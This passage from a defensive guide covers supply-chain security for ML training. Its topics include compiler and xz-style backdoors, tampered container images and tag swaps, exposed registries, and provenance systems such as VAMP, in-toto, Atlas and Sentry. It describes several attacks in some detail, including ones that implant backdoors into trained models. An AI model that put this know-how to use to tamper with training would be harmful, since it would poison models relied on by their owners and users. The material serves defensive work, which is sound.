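*ImpNet* affects deployment only. A team that suspects its compiler can recompile the same saved model with a clean compiler. This wouldn't be enough if the compiler ran during training. PyTorch's `torch.compile`, introduced in 2023, translates a model's calculations, including those that produce the gradients, during training. An altered compiler could change the gradients and so the parameters, and the damage would remain after the team replaced the compiler.

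If the image classifier uses `torch.compile`, the team should add the compilers it relies on to the inventory. On NVIDIA hardware, these include Triton, which generates code for graphics processors, and NVIDIA's assembler. PyTorch keeps compiled code in a cache folder and may reuse it in the next run. Anyone who can write to that folder may be able to change what the run executes, so each run should start with an empty cache.

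### Why clean source code doesn't guarantee a clean binary

The attack on xz shows how far a binary can differ from the source code that people read. xz is a compression tool, and its library, liblzma, is part of almost every Linux system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the project and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, both with a backdoor.

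The attacker had divided the backdoor between two places. Part of the malicious code was hidden in the public repository, in compressed files that looked like ordinary test data, so someone who read all the repository's C code would not have found the backdoor. The instructions for extracting the hidden code were only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions normally build from. When somebody built a Debian or Red Hat package for common 64-bit processors, these instructions unpacked the code and added it to liblzma.

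On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads liblzma indirectly, and the altered library let anyone with a certain private key run commands without logging in. Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, discovered the attack on 28 March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several distributions, including Debian and Fedora, but not their main stable releases. It targeted servers in general, and nothing suggests that it changed any model. But Python's compression module uses the same library, so a similar attack could run inside a training process.

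Even source code that matches its release archive exactly isn't enough, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described an attack in three steps:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password whenever it compiles it.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into any new compiler it produces.
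3. The attacker compiles this version once, and then restores the original source code.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. But anyone who compiles the compiler with the existing binary gets another altered compiler, which again adds the secret password to the login program. Even careful reading of the source code can't reveal the attack.

Simpler compiler attacks have happened outside the laboratory. In 2015, iPhone developers downloaded an altered copy of Apple's Xcode development tools from unofficial sites, and it added malicious code to their apps. A compiler altered in this way could attack the image classifier by recognising OpenCV's resizing function and making it pick pixels instead of averaging them. Stokes and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model by assuming that the software tools are secure.

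### Checks for a compiled library

A team can gather evidence of where OpenCV's machine code came from, even though it can't read the code itself. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

| Check | OpenCV | PyTorch | NVIDIA's CUDA libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publisher's signature | Not for wheels | Not for wheels | For NVIDIA's Linux repositories, not for wheels |
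| Build attestation | Generally not for wheels up to 2025 | Generally not for wheels up to 2025 | Generally not for wheels up to 2025 |
| Own build from source | Yes, but may include a ready-made Intel library | Yes, but needs NVIDIA's closed software for NVIDIA hardware | Not for the main libraries, such as cuBLAS and cuDNN |
| Independent reproducible build | Not an established check for the official wheels | Not an established check for the official wheels | Outsiders can't rebuild the closed libraries |
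| Diverse double-compiling | Possible for the C++ compiler | Possible for the C++ compiler, not for NVIDIA's | Not possible for outsiders |

The team can use different checks for different libraries. For example, it can build OpenCV itself and accept NVIDIA's libraries based on a hash, as long as the inventory records how each library was checked.

#### Hashes and signatures

The installer already checks each wheel's hash against the lock file. This takes almost no effort and proves that the file is the listed one, but it would not have helped against the xz attack, because the malicious archives matched their published hashes.

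A signature also protects against somebody who takes over the download server but not the signing key. The team has to obtain the right public key and watch for legitimate key changes. PyPI stopped accepting authors' traditional PGP signatures in 2023, partly because few people could use them. A team that wants a conventional signature can install OpenCV from Debian, whose installer checks signed lists of package hashes. Debian builds this package itself, and its version may be older than the one on PyPI. Signatures are easier to get for the C# pipeline, since Microsoft signs its ML.NET packages, including the compiled maths routines.

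Jia Tan signed the malicious xz archives with a genuine key, so a valid signature gave no protection against that attack.

#### Build attestations

A build attestation, which links the binary to its source commit and build system, takes the team seconds to check, but the publisher has to set up an automated build that produces it. SLSA grades such evidence in build levels:

| Level | Requirement | What the evidence can establish |
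|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The publisher supplies provenance | How the publisher reports building the file; easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | The named service issued the record, and nobody has changed it since |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Forging the record would require an attack on the build service itself |

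Level 3 prevents one project's build from interfering with another's, but it doesn't involve checking the source code. If the named commit is malicious, the attestation will correctly describe a malicious build. The attestation may also include little information about the compiler and the other tools the service used.

An attestation could have helped with xz if the binary had been built from the public commit, which lacked the extra instructions. If the binary had been built from the release archive, the attestation would have recorded that archive as the source, and somebody would still have had to compare the archive with the repository.

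PyPI shows whether a file has an attestation. Publishers can supply one only when they upload the file, so a team that stays on an old version can't expect one to appear later. pip has traditionally installed packages without checking attestations, so the team should use a separate tool, such as `pypi-attestations`, before it approves a wheel. It should also compare the repository named in the attestation with the project's real one, because an attacker's own project can have a valid attestation.

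If a library has no attestation, the team can ask its publisher for one. The team shouldn't treat a missing attestation as a sign of tampering, because it would then have to reject much of PyPI.

#### Building from source

When the team compiles OpenCV itself, it no longer has to trust the publisher's build machine, the upload or the package index. It knows which commit it used and can record the wheel's digest in the lock file. The remaining risks are malicious source code, altered compilers and anything the build downloads.

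The OpenCV packaging project estimates that a build takes between five minutes and more than two hours, depending on the hardware. Repeating the build for every security update, including updates to the decoders inside OpenCV, is a larger burden for the team. PyTorch takes longer to build and needs far more memory. Building it for NVIDIA hardware also requires NVIDIA's compiler and libraries, so the result still depends on NVIDIA.

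Building OpenCV from source also needs checking, because on common Intel and AMD processors the build by default downloads a precompiled Intel library that speeds up image processing. The build instructions identify this library only by an MD5 digest, which is too weak. The team can turn the library off with `WITH_IPP=OFF` and accept slower processing, or record a SHA-256 digest for it and treat it as another binary in the inventory.

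xz teaches a further precaution. The team should build from a full commit hash in the repository and not from a release archive, unless it has compared the two. It should also run the build without internet access, after downloading and checking the inputs, so that the build instructions can't fetch anything unexpected.

#### Reproducible builds by independent parties

If the team's wheel has a different digest from the official one on PyPI, this doesn't show that either is malicious, since untampered builds of the same commit often differ. Build programs may record the time, folder names or the type of machine. For example, OpenCV's build summary normally includes the build time and the host's operating system version, and the compiler stores this text in the library.

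A reproducible build removes such differences. The publisher fixes the source commit, the versions of all the tools and the build settings, and replaces the current time with a fixed date. Anyone who repeats the build should then get an identical file. If an attacker tampered with the package by altering only the publisher's build machine, the team, a university and a Linux distribution that each rebuilt it would get a different digest from the one listed on PyPI. To escape detection, the attacker would have to alter every builder's machine in the same way, or alter something they all use.

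Matching builds from several builders are stronger evidence than an attestation because nobody has to trust a build service's record. But the builds could also match if all the builders used the same malicious source. Everyone who built xz from the release archive with the same tools could have obtained the same backdoored library. The builders should therefore take the source from the repository and, if possible, get their compilers from different places.

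Most of the work comes at the beginning, when somebody has to find every source of variation. After that, checking mainly takes computing time and the effort of investigating mismatches. Debian, which packages both OpenCV and PyTorch, has long worked on making its packages reproducible and publishes the results of repeat builds. Those results apply to Debian's files, not to the wheels on PyPI.

Only 11 of the 50 machine-learning projects that Gao and colleagues examined had at least ten relevant discussions of reproducible builds. Some of those discussions may have been about repeatable training results rather than builds, so a team can't assume that a popular framework offers build instructions that outsiders can follow exactly.

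The team can get part of the benefit without a perfect match. A tool such as diffoscope unpacks two wheels and lists their differences. If only the build time differs, the official wheel was probably built from the same source without tampering. If the machine code of the resizing function differs, the team needs to find out why, though the cause may just be a different compiler version.

#### Diverse double-compiling

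Reproducible builds don't detect an altered compiler if all the builders use it. David A. Wheeler developed a check for this problem called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, unrelated compiler to test whether the first matches its source code. He described it in a 2005 paper and his 2009 doctoral thesis.

GCC is a common compiler for OpenCV on Linux. To check a copy of GCC, the team needs its exact source code and a different compiler, such as Clang. The check has three steps:

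1. The team compiles GCC's source with Clang. The result is a working GCC, but its machine code looks different because Clang produced it.
2. The team uses this new GCC to compile the same source again.
3. The team compares the second result with what the suspect GCC produces from its own source.

The two GCC programs were built by different compilers from the same source code, so they should translate any program the same way. If the build is reproducible, the files in the last step should be identical. If the suspect GCC contains Thompson's hidden changes, it will insert them into its output, and the files will differ. The attack goes undetected only if Clang inserts the same changes, so the second compiler should have a separate history.

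A match proves that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to decide whether that source is harmless. The check also doesn't cover the processor or operating system it ran on. It requires a reproducible build of the compiler and enough expertise to explain a mismatch. Wheeler carried it out on GCC, so it is practical for a large compiler, but few training teams will do it themselves. A more realistic option for them is to choose a Linux distribution that checks how its compilers were built.

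Nobody outside NVIDIA can do the same for NVIDIA's CUDA compiler, because its complete source code isn't public. Clang can also compile CUDA programs, but it normally relies on NVIDIA's closed-source assembler for the last step. A team that trains on NVIDIA hardware therefore has to trust some of NVIDIA's binaries. It can download them from the official source, pin their digests and check that every training server has the same files.

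## Checking the containers used for training

Checking every wheel during the build achieves little if somebody can replace or alter the finished container image, so the image needs its own checks.

### Layers, manifest and digest

Docker builds an image from a text file of instructions called a Dockerfile. A simple one for the classifier looks like this:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
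COPY requirements.txt .
RUN python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps \
  --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
COPY train.py .
CMD ["python", "train.py"]
```

The FROM line reuses all the layers of the official Python image. Each COPY and RUN instruction then adds a layer, an archive of the files the instruction added, changed or deleted. The CMD line only sets the command that runs when the container starts.

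When Docker starts a container, it stacks the layers into one file system. If two layers contain the same file, programs read the copy in the upper layer. An extra RUN line could therefore overwrite PyTorch's DataLoader without changing the layer that contains the official PyTorch files.

Deleting a file in an upper layer only hides it, and anyone with the image can still extract it from the layer below. Passwords and access keys can leak this way. Techzine's *Docker Hub contains treasure trove of 10,000+ images with exposed secrets* reports that the security firm Flare found 10,456 images with exposed keys on Docker Hub in November 2025. If a build leaves the key for uploading to the team's registry in a layer, anyone who can download the image can also replace it.

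Two small text files hold an image together. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Spec*, the industry standard for image formats, calls them the configuration and the manifest. The configuration contains the start command, the environment variables and a hash of every uncompressed layer. The manifest lists the digest and size of the configuration and of every layer as the registry stores it, usually compressed. The image's own digest is the hash of the manifest. Slightly simplified:

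```
layer digest  = SHA-256(compressed layer)
config digest = SHA-256(start-up settings, hashes of uncompressed layers)
image digest  = SHA-256(config digest, layer digests, sizes)
```

Changing one character of `train.py` changes the digest of its layer, which changes the manifest and therefore the image digest. Docker recalculates the hashes when it downloads an image and rejects anything that doesn't match, so a team that got the image digest from a trustworthy source can download the image from an untrustworthy one.

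Official images usually exist for several types of processor. The digest then often belongs to an image index, which lists one manifest for each type, so the digest covers all of them. Docker also shows an image ID, which has traditionally been the hash of the configuration alone. The team should record the digest, which it needs to request the same image from the registry again.

### Where an alteration can enter

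A pinned digest catches only some of the ways to alter a container:

| Point of entry | Example | Does a digest recorded earlier catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base image | An intruder uploads an altered Python image under the usual tag | Yes |
| Build instructions | An extra line overwrites a PyTorch file | No, because the build produces a new image with a new digest |
| Package fetched during the build | The package index supplies an altered wheel | No, but the hashes in the lock file do |
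| Registry | Someone uploads an altered training image under an existing tag | Yes |
| Start-up settings | Someone changes the start command or an environment variable when launching the job | No |
| Running container | Someone logs in and edits a PyTorch file | No |

An image's digest covers its configuration, which includes start-up settings such as the start command and environment variables. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Configuration* treats these settings as defaults, so whoever starts the container can override them without changing the digest.

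Stokes and colleagues say that a model's creator should check containers, along with other components, against signed hashes before training. This check protects the image until the container starts.

### Exposed registries

Replacing an image in a registry can be as simple as uploading another one under the same name and tag. The security company Trend Micro warned in *Exposed Container Registries* that anyone with write access could do this. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser, two researchers at the company, measured how often strangers have such access.

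They scanned the public IPv4 internet and found 8,817 registries that looked private but required no login. From how the registries answered different kinds of web request, they estimated that 6,259 (71%) would accept uploads, but they did not test this by uploading anything. They also cite better evidence from an independent researcher, who found 4,569 open registries and pushed harmless images to 3,719 of them (81%).

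Some of these registries may be decoys. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) describes a similar scan on 1 August 2022, which found up to 8,076 open registries. Five days later, a group of them on Amazon's network no longer responded. These had all contained the same single image, so the researchers suspected that they belonged to another research project. According to the paper, open registries are so common because Docker's registry software doesn't restrict who can write to it by default.

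Oliveira and Fiser examined 3,579 registries in detail and found 1,453 different AI models in the images, almost half of them in ONNX, a format for exchanging trained models. They counted 480 AI-related images, compared with none in 2023. Part of that rise may come from a wider search, because their earlier work covered only registries hosted by cloud providers. Trend Micro later announced that the number of exposed registries had doubled since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the 8,076 found in 2022.

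*Silent Sabotage* has no date, but the comparison with 2023 means it appeared after that year. PromptRiskDB's copy of MITRE's record of the case gives the date 26 September 2023, which doesn't fit. Trend Micro's announcement calls the case a "real-world data poisoning attack", whereas PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack* classes it as an exercise. The original study supports classing it as an exercise, because Oliveira and Fiser simulated the attack in a mock-up environment, where they took a model out of an image, changed its parameters and put the image back.

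That is model poisoning, as the term is used here. An attacker with the same access to a training image could alter PyTorch instead. None of these reports describes a real attacker changing a training image, so they are evidence that such attacks are possible, but not of how common they are.

The classifier's team can test its registry by trying to read from and write to it without logging in, from outside the company's network. Only the build service's account should be able to upload images, and the training server's account should only be able to download them. Some registries can also forbid changes to existing tags.

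### From the base image to a signed training image

#### Choosing and pinning the base

Every container image inherits the contents of its base image, including any malware. In 2022, Trend Micro's *Security Breaks* reported on a Docker Hub account called "alpineos" whose malicious images had drawn over 150,000 downloads. The account's name looked plausible because Alpine is a genuine and very popular base image.

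Docker Official Images are a safer choice because Docker, the company, pays a team to review and publish them. Docker also offers free Hardened Images, which come with signatures, provenance and an SBOM, and contain less software to check. A genuine publisher can still release a malicious image, as happened in 2026.

The FROM line in the example gives both a tag and a digest. Docker uses the digest to select the image, and the tag is only a version label for readers. To update the base image, the team changes the digest in the Dockerfile, so the update goes through the same review as any other code change.

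#### Building in isolation

The build should run on a fresh machine that no other project uses. It should fetch Python packages only from the team's private index and check them against the lock file. It should install system packages from a dated snapshot of Debian's archive. Otherwise, `apt-get install` fetches whatever versions Debian currently offers, so the same Dockerfile can produce different images on different days.

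A build for an outsider's proposed change should never have the upload key or the right to sign. It also shouldn't share a cache of finished layers with the release build, because the release build could reuse a layer that the outsider's code had altered.

#### Signing the digest

After the upload, the registry returns the new image's digest, and the build service signs that digest. It shouldn't sign the tag, because someone could move the tag to another image between the upload and the signing, and the service would then sign the wrong image.

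The signature is a separate item in the registry, so adding one doesn't alter the image. Under version 1.1 of the standard, the signature has a field called "subject" that contains the image's digest, and a client can look up everything in the registry that refers to a given digest (the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024)). Copying an image to another registry with ordinary Docker commands can leave its signature behind.

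#### Refusing unsigned images

Something has to check the signature before the container starts. Many clusters use Kubernetes, which distributes containers across servers. Kubernetes can pass each new job to an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects the job. The controller looks up the image's digest, fetches the signature and checks it against the team's list of accepted signers.

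If the job specifies the image by tag, the controller should replace the tag with the digest it has just checked. Otherwise someone could point the tag at a different image before the server downloads it. Some controllers have a mode that only reports violations, which is useful for testing but doesn't block any jobs. The team should also configure Kubernetes to reject new training jobs when the controller isn't running.

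The classifier's rented server runs Docker without Kubernetes, so the team has to put the check in the script that starts training. With cosign, a common signing tool, it looks like this:

```
cosign verify \
  --certificate-identity "$BUILD_WORKFLOW" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER" \
  "$REGISTRY/classifier@$DIGEST"
```

The script should stop if this command fails, and otherwise start the container by the same digest. Anyone allowed to use Docker on the server can bypass the script, so the team should keep that group small.

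### Signing tools and the end of Docker Content Trust

Cosign belongs to Sigstore, an open-source signing project, and Notation belongs to the Notary Project. Both tools store signatures in the registry beside the image. They differ mainly in how they establish who signed the image.

| | Cosign | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Signer's identity | A short-lived certificate tied to a login, such as a GitHub Actions workflow, or a key pair | A certificate from an authority that the team trusts |
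| Public record of signatures | Usually an entry in Sigstore's transparency log | None needed |
| State of development | Version 3.1.2 was the latest in release notes from 2026 | Version 1.3.0 came out in February 2025, followed by a test release of version 2 |
| Admission controller | Kyverno | Ratify with Gatekeeper, or Kyverno |
| Best suited to | Teams without their own certificates | Organisations that already run a certificate authority |

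Cosign's short-lived certificates remove the need to guard a signing key for years, but the public log normally reveals who signed and the image's digest, which some companies may not want for private images. Notation avoids this, but somebody has to run the certificate authority and protect the keys. *Simplify Image Signing and Verification with Notary Project and Trusted Signing* (YiZha, 2025) describes a Microsoft service, then in public preview, that Notation users can sign with.

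Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* explains that cosign now stores a signature and the material for checking it offline in a single bundle, a format that was optional in version 2.6. This suits a training server without internet access, although the server also needs a saved copy of Sigstore's trusted keys. According to Sigstore's release notes, version 3.1 can verify both the old and new formats. An admission controller with an older built-in copy of cosign may not recognise the new format, so the team should test the controller before upgrading cosign.

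Docker will shut down the service behind Docker Content Trust, the older system, on 8 December 2026, after several scheduled four-hour outages in July and August meant to expose anyone still relying on it. The service's server software, Notary v1, dates from 2015 and no longer has maintainers. Notation doesn't depend on Notary v1, despite the similar name. Fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub downloads used Content Trust, and ordinary downloads will continue to work. Microsoft says support in Azure's registry will end on 31 March 2028.

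A team should search its scripts for `DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST=1`. Docker says that turning this setting off is the fastest way to keep downloads working, but doing so also removes the signature check, so the team should have a replacement ready first. If the signed images came from another publisher, only that publisher, not Docker, can sign them again with cosign or Notation.

Content Trust verified tags, so it could confirm which image a publisher meant by the tag "3.12". Cosign and Notation sign digests, so their signatures show that the signer approved an image, but not that a tag should currently point to it.

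### One tag and two training runs

Suppose the classifier's team trains every Monday with the image `classifier:stable`. Between two runs, an attacker steals the upload key for the registry. The attacker downloads the image, adds a layer with an altered PyTorch DataLoader, uploads the result and moves the tag "stable" to it. The shortened digests here are invented:

| | First Monday | Second Monday |
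|---|---|---|
| Image behind the tag "stable" | 7c1e… (genuine) | d904… (altered) |
| Job that uses the tag | Runs 7c1e… | Runs d904… |
| Job that uses the digest 7c1e… | Runs 7c1e… | Runs 7c1e… |
| Job that uses the tag and requires the build service's signature | Runs 7c1e… | Stops, because d904… has no accepted signature |

The job description that uses the tag is the same on both Mondays, as are the training script and the lock file, so nothing in the team's repository shows that the second model was trained with different software. The job that uses the digest never requests the altered image. If the attacker also deletes the genuine image from the registry, that job fails on any server without a saved copy. This interrupts training but doesn't poison the model.

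A saved copy makes tags even less predictable. If the server still has the first Monday's image, `docker run` uses it without checking the registry to see where the tag now points. A newly rented server has no copy and downloads the altered image. The team could then train on two servers with the same command and get a backdoor in only one of the models.

### Valid signatures that offer little protection

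An attacker who can write to the registry can sign an altered image with their own account and upload that signature too. As Sigstore's instructions explain, cosign's verification command therefore requires the user to specify the expected signer's identity and the service that authenticated it.

People can defeat this check by entering a pattern that matches every identity. A pattern that matches everything in the company's GitHub account is also too broad, because a test workflow in a forgotten repository could then sign training images. The classifier's rule should name one repository, one workflow and one branch. The team can test the rule by signing a harmless image with a different account and confirming that the training server refuses it.

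An image's signature normally stays valid after somebody finds a flaw in the software, so an attacker can move the tag back to an older signed image that contains the flaw, and the signature check will pass. Pinning the current digest prevents this, as does rejecting images built before a certain date.

Current images have known flaws too. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) scanned 52,895 of the most exposed images on Docker Hub, measured by downloads of each image and of others built on it. They found at least one known vulnerability in 96.3% of the images and a critical one in 93.4%. Like the OpenCV bugs, these are accidental flaws that could let an intruder in, although many may be in programs that a training run never uses.

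The figures depend heavily on the scanner. Kapelinski and colleagues combined the results of three vulnerability scanners. All three agreed on only 2.7% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while 66.8% appeared in just one scanner's results. Trivy also failed on about one image in five, mostly because several copies running at once competed for the same cache. A team that requires a clean scan before signing should treat a failed scan as a reason to stop, and shouldn't read a short list of findings as proof that an image is safe.

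### Software that enters from outside the image

#### Files mounted from the host

Training jobs usually mount folders from the server into the container for data and finished models. A mounted folder hides whatever the image has at the same location. If somebody mounts a folder over Python's package directory, the container runs the PyTorch in that folder, and the image's digest and signature still pass every check. Developers sometimes mount their code folder so that they can edit the training script without rebuilding the image, and then the checks don't cover that code.

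The classifier's container should mount the photographs read-only, have one writable folder for results, and run code only from the image. The launch script or admission controller can enforce a list of permitted mounts, and it should also check the start command and environment variables. The `PYTHONPATH` variable, for example, can make Python load packages from a mounted data folder before it looks in the image.

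#### Packages installed at start-up

Some start scripts run `pip install` each time the container starts, often to add one package without waiting for a new build. Two runs of the same image a week apart can then use different software. All packages should go into the image during the build. Docker's `--read-only` option makes the container's own file system unchangeable, so later installations there fail. Packages can still be installed in writable folders and temporary storage, which is another reason to block internet access.

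Without that option, Docker keeps changes in a writable layer on top of the image. These changes remain when the same container is stopped and restarted, so an edit like the one alleged at ByteDance could affect every later run. Each run should therefore start a new container from the image. `docker diff` lists the files that have changed since Docker created a container, but not changes in mounted folders or changes that exist only in memory.

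#### Graphics drivers

The image digest doesn't cover the graphics driver, so the team should record the driver version and the hashes of its library files on every server. They should then compare those hashes with the hashes of the same files in NVIDIA's signed packages. The version number alone isn't enough, because an altered driver can report any number.

NVIDIA's container software runs with administrator rights, so it needs prompt updates. In 2025, researchers at Wiz found a flaw in it that let a malicious image take over the server (CVE-2025-23266). An environment variable in the image made the software load a library from that image while setting up the container, before any training code ran. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

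As with the inventory, it is safer to check the driver files from a separate, trusted machine. Some hardware can also measure what a machine has loaded.

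## Recording and enforcing the checks for each training run

A team that knows the right checks can still train with altered software if somebody in a hurry skips one. The image classifier's team therefore needs a rule that training starts only if every component in the inventory passes its checks, and that the finished model comes with a signed record of what was used to make it.

To enforce the rule, the team can keep a signed list of approved components and their digests, and let only one small launch program start training jobs. The program runs on a separate machine and does the same five things every Monday:

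1. It checks the signature on the approved list.
2. It compares every component with the list: the code commit, the lock file, the container image, the server's driver files and the photographs.
3. If a component is missing or has a different digest, it stops and keeps the rejected file for investigation.
4. Otherwise, it starts the container by the digest it has just checked.
5. After training, it computes the model's digest and signs a record that links the model to its components.

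The servers that use the model should reject any model without such a record. Otherwise a developer could train one on another machine and deploy it unchecked.

### VAMP's manifests

Stokes and colleagues designed VAMP (2021) to keep this kind of record. It adapts AMP, an earlier system for authenticating photographs, videos and audio clips. Each dataset, software component and model gets its own manifest, a signed record that is unrelated to the manifest inside a container image. A simplified one for the classifier could look like this, with invented digests:

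```
ObjectID:             image classifier, run of 5 October 2026
MasterCopyLocator:    team model store, classifier/2026-10-05
EncodingInformation:  safetensors
Copyright:            the team's company
ObjectHash:           SHA-256 3fa9…
OriginManifestID:     training photographs     b710…
                      validation photographs   22ce…
                      training code            e85d…
                      lock file                904b…
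                      PyTorch wheel            6c1f…
                      OpenCV wheel             d3a7…
                      container image          15b8…
                      graphics driver          48f0…
Signature:            made with the team's private key
```

`ObjectHash` ties the manifest to the model file. VAMP uses SHA-2 hashes, the family that includes SHA-256. For a large or streamed dataset, the `ChunkDigest` field holds an ordered list of hashes, one for each part of the file. The training program can then check the parts in parallel or as they arrive.

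The entries under `OriginManifestID` link the model to the manifests of its components. If the team had started from a downloaded model, that model's manifest would be in the list too, with its own links to the data and software used to make it. Anyone with all the manifests can follow these links back to the original sources. In the example, each link is the hash of the component's manifest, because somebody could point a plain name at a different manifest as easily as they could move a tag.

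VAMP can embed a manifest in the file it describes or store it separately. Embedding keeps the two together but changes the file. For example, adding a manifest to the top of the C# pipeline's sales table might prevent the existing program from reading the table. A detached manifest leaves the file unchanged and can be stored beside it, as `sales.csv.man` for `sales.csv`, or in VAMP's online database. An attacker can delete a detached manifest more easily than an embedded one, so the launch program has to treat a missing manifest as a failure.

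The creator of each component signs its manifest and proves their identity with an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use. The team still has to decide which names to accept for each component. Stokes and colleagues expected this to be easier than for news media because there were far fewer datasets and models than photographs and videos. That argument is weaker now that public hosts offer more than a million models.

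VAMP also writes each uploaded manifest, or only its hash, to an append-only ledger. The ledger returns a receipt, which lets a user confirm later, without contacting the ledger, that it contains the manifest. The ledger records the order in which manifests arrived, which a signature alone can't prove because the signer's clock may be wrong. Suppose an attacker steals the team's key on Thursday, signs a poisoned model's manifest and dates the manifest Monday. The signature is valid, but the ledger shows that the manifest arrived after Wednesday's entries.

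### What VAMP leaves unproven

The model's creator checks the components, trains the model and then signs a VAMP manifest listing them, but the design doesn't prove that the training used those components. A dishonest creator could check a clean copy of PyTorch, train with an altered one and sign a manifest that names the clean copy. Malware on the creator's machine could cause the same result without the creator's knowledge.

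Stokes and colleagues exclude this case because their threat model assumes that every computer's operating system, the VAMP service, its database, the software tools, the ledger and the certificate authorities are secure. They justify this by saying that they designed VAMP with security as the main consideration. That may be true of their own service, but it can't make a rented training server secure.

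The VAMP paper describes a service built on Microsoft's Azure cloud and tested with C# programs that use ML.NET. It reports no tests against attacks and no measurements of how much VAMP slows training, so it supports VAMP as a design but doesn't show how well the design works under attack.

The manifest also has no fields for the random seed, the training settings or the start time, which a training record needs. VAMP kept AMP's fields, including one for copyright, and only renamed `MediaID` to `ObjectID`.

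### in-toto

A record of components doesn't establish that the right people carried out the right steps. In-toto, an open-source framework from 2019, lets a pipeline's owner specify who may carry out each step and in what order, and lets recipients check the result against that plan (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, *Atlas*, 2025).

For the classifier, the plan could have three steps: commit the code, build the container image and train the model. Whoever carries out a step signs a list of the digests of its input and output files. A verifier checks that an approved key signed each list and that the output of one step matches the input of the next. If an attacker swaps the image between the build and training steps, the digests don't match.

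In-toto relies on each step's signer to report honestly. Malware on the build machine, like that at SolarWinds, could report the correct digest of a poisoned image.

### Atlas

Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel, makes such false reports harder to produce by running the pipeline in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose hardware can sign a measurement of the software it loaded.

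Before a pipeline uses a dataset, model or program, Atlas hashes it and has a verification service check it. The service first compares the signature and hash with known good values. It then examines evidence that earlier steps ran on the expected hardware and software, and finally traces the component's history as far back as the user's policy requires. After training, Atlas signs a record of the run with a key generated inside the trusted environment. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so changing an old record invalidates every later record that depends on it.

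Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mainly from creating manifests. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. The researchers call these findings preliminary and don't publish the underlying run times.

The security analysis consists of reasoning about the design, without simulated attacks. The prototype runs verification in the same helper container that collects the records, so it lacks an independent verifier. Support for measuring GPUs (graphics processors) and for training on several servers was still future work.

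### Sentry

Sentry, by contrast, checks models and datasets when they reach the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain that hashing a model on the main processor is slow, taking up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. Some systems also load data directly from storage into the GPU, so a check on the main processor would miss it.

Sentry does the hashing on the GPU. Its fastest method was 11 to 269 times faster than the ordinary one, depending on the model and hash function. Checking small batches of CIFAR-10 photographs on the GPU took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the data, compared with 41% on the CPU. For a text dataset, it took 5%, compared with 76% on the CPU.

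Training code usually shuffles the examples, which is a problem for an ordinary hash because it depends on their order. Sentry therefore hashes each example separately and adds up the results:

dataset digest = *h*(*M*<sub>1</sub>) + *h*(*M*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *h*(*M*<sub>k</sub>) (mod *q*)

Here *h* is a hash function, *M*<sub>1</sub> to *M*<sub>k</sub> are the examples, and "mod *q*" means the remainder after division by *q*. If three examples hash to 7, 5 and 9 and *q* is 10, the hashes add up to 21 and the digest is 1, regardless of their order. Real digests consist of many such sums, which makes forgery impractical.

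This design has consequences for a defender:

- The sum is complete only after the last batch, so Sentry checks the signature when the model has already trained on all the data once. The team has to throw the model away if the check fails.
- The sum is the same for every order, so it can't reveal the batch-order attack described earlier.
- Gan and Ghodsi describe a digest of each image's pixels and don't mention including its label. The team should protect the labels separately.
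- The digest covers decoded pixels, so it could reveal a decoder that draws a trigger on images. But genuine JPEG decoders can also differ slightly, so the team would have to use the same decoder as the dataset's publisher.
- Sentry hashes the images before the code resizes or augments them, so it doesn't detect changes in those steps.

Sentry doesn't check the training code at all, and it assumes that the user's own machine is secure. It currently supports only NVIDIA GPUs.

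### Six claims about a training run

The most detailed list of what to record comes from Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. They wrote it for large language models, but it fits the classifier too:

| Claim | What it records | Example for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Names, versions or digests, and how the code samples the data | Digest of the photographs and the rule for splitting off a validation set |
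| Code | Scripts, configuration and commits | Full commit hash of the training code |
| Dependencies and environment | Lock files, container image digest, versions of important libraries | Hash-checked lock file, image digest, PyTorch version |
| Training settings | Optimiser, learning rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, in hashed form | Batch size of 128 and the seed for shuffling |
| Computing hardware | Type of accelerator, driver and toolchain versions, in hashed form | GPU model and driver version |
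| The run itself | Start and end times, checksum of the logs, digests of the output | Monday's times and the model's digest |

The hashed entries keep details private, but an investigator can't read a driver version from its hash, so the classifier's team should also store the readable values.

In this proposal, the claims are in-toto attestations signed through Sigstore, and each contains the digest of the file it describes. A program that Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate checks a file's attestations before the file enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate also scans packages and blocks file formats that can run code while loading. It then allows the file, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine.

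One example is a downloaded model that has no signer's identity and is in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can load the model there and watch for unexpected programs or network connections. The gate would block the model if any appeared.

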